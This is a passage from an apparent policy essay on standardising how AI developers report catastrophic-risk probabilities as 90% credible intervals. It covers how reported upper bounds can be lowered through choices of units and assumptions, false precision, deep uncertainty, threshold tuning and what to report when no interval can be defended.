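Suppose a regulator requires a 90% credible interval and nothing else. The developer could begin with an interval that covers everything in the specimen except the unlisted scenarios, and then lower its upper end one step at a time:

| Step | Upper end of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Include model error and the chance that safeguards fail | 0.004 |
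| Assume that safeguards work | 0.0017 |
| Leave out model error | 0.001 |
| Run the interval from the 0th to the 90th percentile | 0.0006 |
| Report the frequency per model, with ten equally risky models in use | 0.00006 |
| Report it per month | 0.000005 |

The last figure is 800 times lower than the first. Every row is a correct 90% interval for some quantity under some assumptions, so the regulator could not accuse the developer of breaking the rule. The developer need not intend to deceive anyone, because its engineers might normally use monthly figures for individual models.

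Naming the percentiles would prevent only the fourth step. Preventing the others requires the fields for conditions, kinds of uncertainty, unit and period. Fixing the width still helps somewhat, because a developer that could switch to a 50% interval would have one more way to lower the upper end of its reported range.

### False precision

Ziosi and colleagues worry about false precision, part of which comes from reporting too many digits. JCGM considers two significant digits usually enough for an uncertainty, and allows laboratories to round it up. For a risk based on judgement, one digit would often be enough. An interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 does not look precise, and readers can learn more from it about the assessors' doubts than from the word "moderate".

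The coverage level can be falsely precise too. NIST notes that a laboratory can know the level only to the extent that it can justify its assumptions about the distribution, and JCGM adds that the level is especially uncertain near 100%. This is another reason to prefer 90% to 95% or 99%. Readers should treat the 90% as approximate and use the method field to judge how far to rely on it.

The objection is strongest when somebody repeats a number without its range. A convention can set the shortest form a developer may use in its own summaries and press releases, though it cannot stop journalists from quoting only "1 in 10,000". For the running example, the shortest form might be "median 1 in 10,000 a year; 5th to 95th percentiles 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000; assumes safeguards work". That is longer than most companies would like, but short enough for a headline table.

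### Deep uncertainty

Carpenter and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that probabilities lose much of their meaning without a list of the possible events. A probability calculation normally needs distinct, describable events, and nobody can list all the ways advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. If the objection holds, a 95th percentile for the total risk would describe an undefined set of events.

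This is a good argument against printing an interval for "catastrophic AI risk" as a whole. It is weaker against an interval for a list of written scenarios, which Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate. They also observe that other fields could count their harms only after long institutional work. Medicine, for example, took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that let researchers count the side effects of drugs. A common format for risk figures could be an early part of similar work on AI, even if the first figures are poor.

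Some assessors think they can estimate a probability only to within an order of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that these assessors use coarse bands, and compare this method to probability bounds analysis, in which an analyst calculates with intervals instead of single probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, this approach multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it and the probability that harm follows. If each probability has a band one order of magnitude wide, the range for their product spans a factor of 1,000. If each band independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73%. The final range therefore has at least 73% coverage, which isn't enough to justify reporting it as a 90% interval.

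The IPCC is more cautious and attaches no probability to an order of magnitude. It also expects writers to judge their confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues instead combine their bands into quantified estimates and an overall report card. The IPCC's rule is safer if the bands are wrong, but the bands are more useful to someone who has to decide this year whether to release a model.

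Assessors can often convert bands to percentiles by assigning a probability to each band. In the running example, they would assign 5% to frequencies below 1 in 100,000, 45% to each of the next two orders of magnitude, and 5% to frequencies above 1 in 1,000. These four probabilities fix the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If assessors refuse to give the probabilities, the regulator learns that they have no 90% interval.

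Some developers may have several distributions and no good way to weight them. The IPCC's rules allow its reports to present a set of distributions, and a developer could do the same. Suppose one model of an accident gives a 90% interval of 0.00001 to 0.001 for its annual probability, and a rival model gives 0.0001 to 0.01. The developer can print both intervals and add that the combined range of 0.00001 to 0.01 contains about 95% of the probability under either model. This avoids an arbitrary weighting and shows readers how much the models disagree.

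Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that one figure can represent a risk made up of many interacting scenarios. If a developer gave each scenario its own entry, readers could not add up the percentiles to get a total. When laboratories derive several results from one measurement, JCGM asks them to report how the results are correlated, so that others can combine them correctly. Developers would need to report similar information for AI scenarios that depend on the same model and safeguards, or give a separate distribution for the total.

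### Tuning to the threshold

With a fixed format, developers know exactly which number they have to get below a limit, and very little tuning might be needed. If the specimen included model error, its error factor would be 16.6 and its mean 0.00043 a year, which would fail a limit of 0.0004. Reducing the error factor to 15 would lower the mean to 0.00039, which would pass, without changing the median. A tester would need about 3,500 past outcomes to detect that someone's 90% intervals were too narrow by this amount.

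Any limit creates this temptation, even a verbal one, since a developer can argue a risk down from "high" to "moderate". A fixed format at least makes the adjustments easier to trace. Assessors could record their individual judgements before they see the combined result, much as Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest for IPCC authors, and each report could list what had changed since the last one. A developer whose error factor fell from 16.6 to 15 just before a release would have to explain why. The regulator could also ask for the probability of exceeding several levels, such as 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001, so that a developer would gain less from getting just under one of them.

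None of this helps much unless someone independent checks the entry. Ziosi and colleagues describe early AI audits in which the developer selected and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope, and may have been able to block publication of bad results. A reviewer in that position might check that every field was filled in but not whether the error factor was reasonable.

### When nobody can defend a 90% interval

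A convention that always demanded a 95th percentile would encourage people to make one up. The IPCC avoids this by matching what its authors print to what they know, and an AI convention could do something similar:

| What the assessors can defend | What they should print |
|---|---|
| The middle of the distribution but not its tails | The 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles, and the words "95th percentile not assessed" |
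| A limit on one side | A statement such as "at most a 5% chance of more than 0.001 a year" |
| Several distributions without weights | The percentiles of each one |
| An order of magnitude | The band, the words "no coverage level", and the assumptions that matter most |
| Only a direction | Whether the model raises or lowers the risk, and compared with what |
| None of these | The quality of the evidence, how far experts agree, and what would show that the risk was growing |

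Assessors who print the first row should also leave out the mean, because most of it may come from the tail they could not assess. They can still give a minimum for the mean. If they reported only the 17th, 50th and 83rd percentiles in the running example, the mean would have to be at least 0.00011 a year, so a developer with a limit of 0.0001 on the mean would fail whatever the tail looked like.

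The regulator has to decide in advance how to treat a report with no 95th percentile. If it counts as a pass, developers benefit from knowing less about the risk. A regulator could instead treat the risk limit as exceeded until the developer has better evidence, or fall back on capability thresholds and require the stronger safeguards that go with them. Treating the limit as exceeded could block a harmless model for years, since evidence about rare catastrophes accumulates slowly. Using capability thresholds seems more workable, but the developer's report should then make clear that the decision is based on what the model can do, and that nobody has shown the risk to be below the limit.
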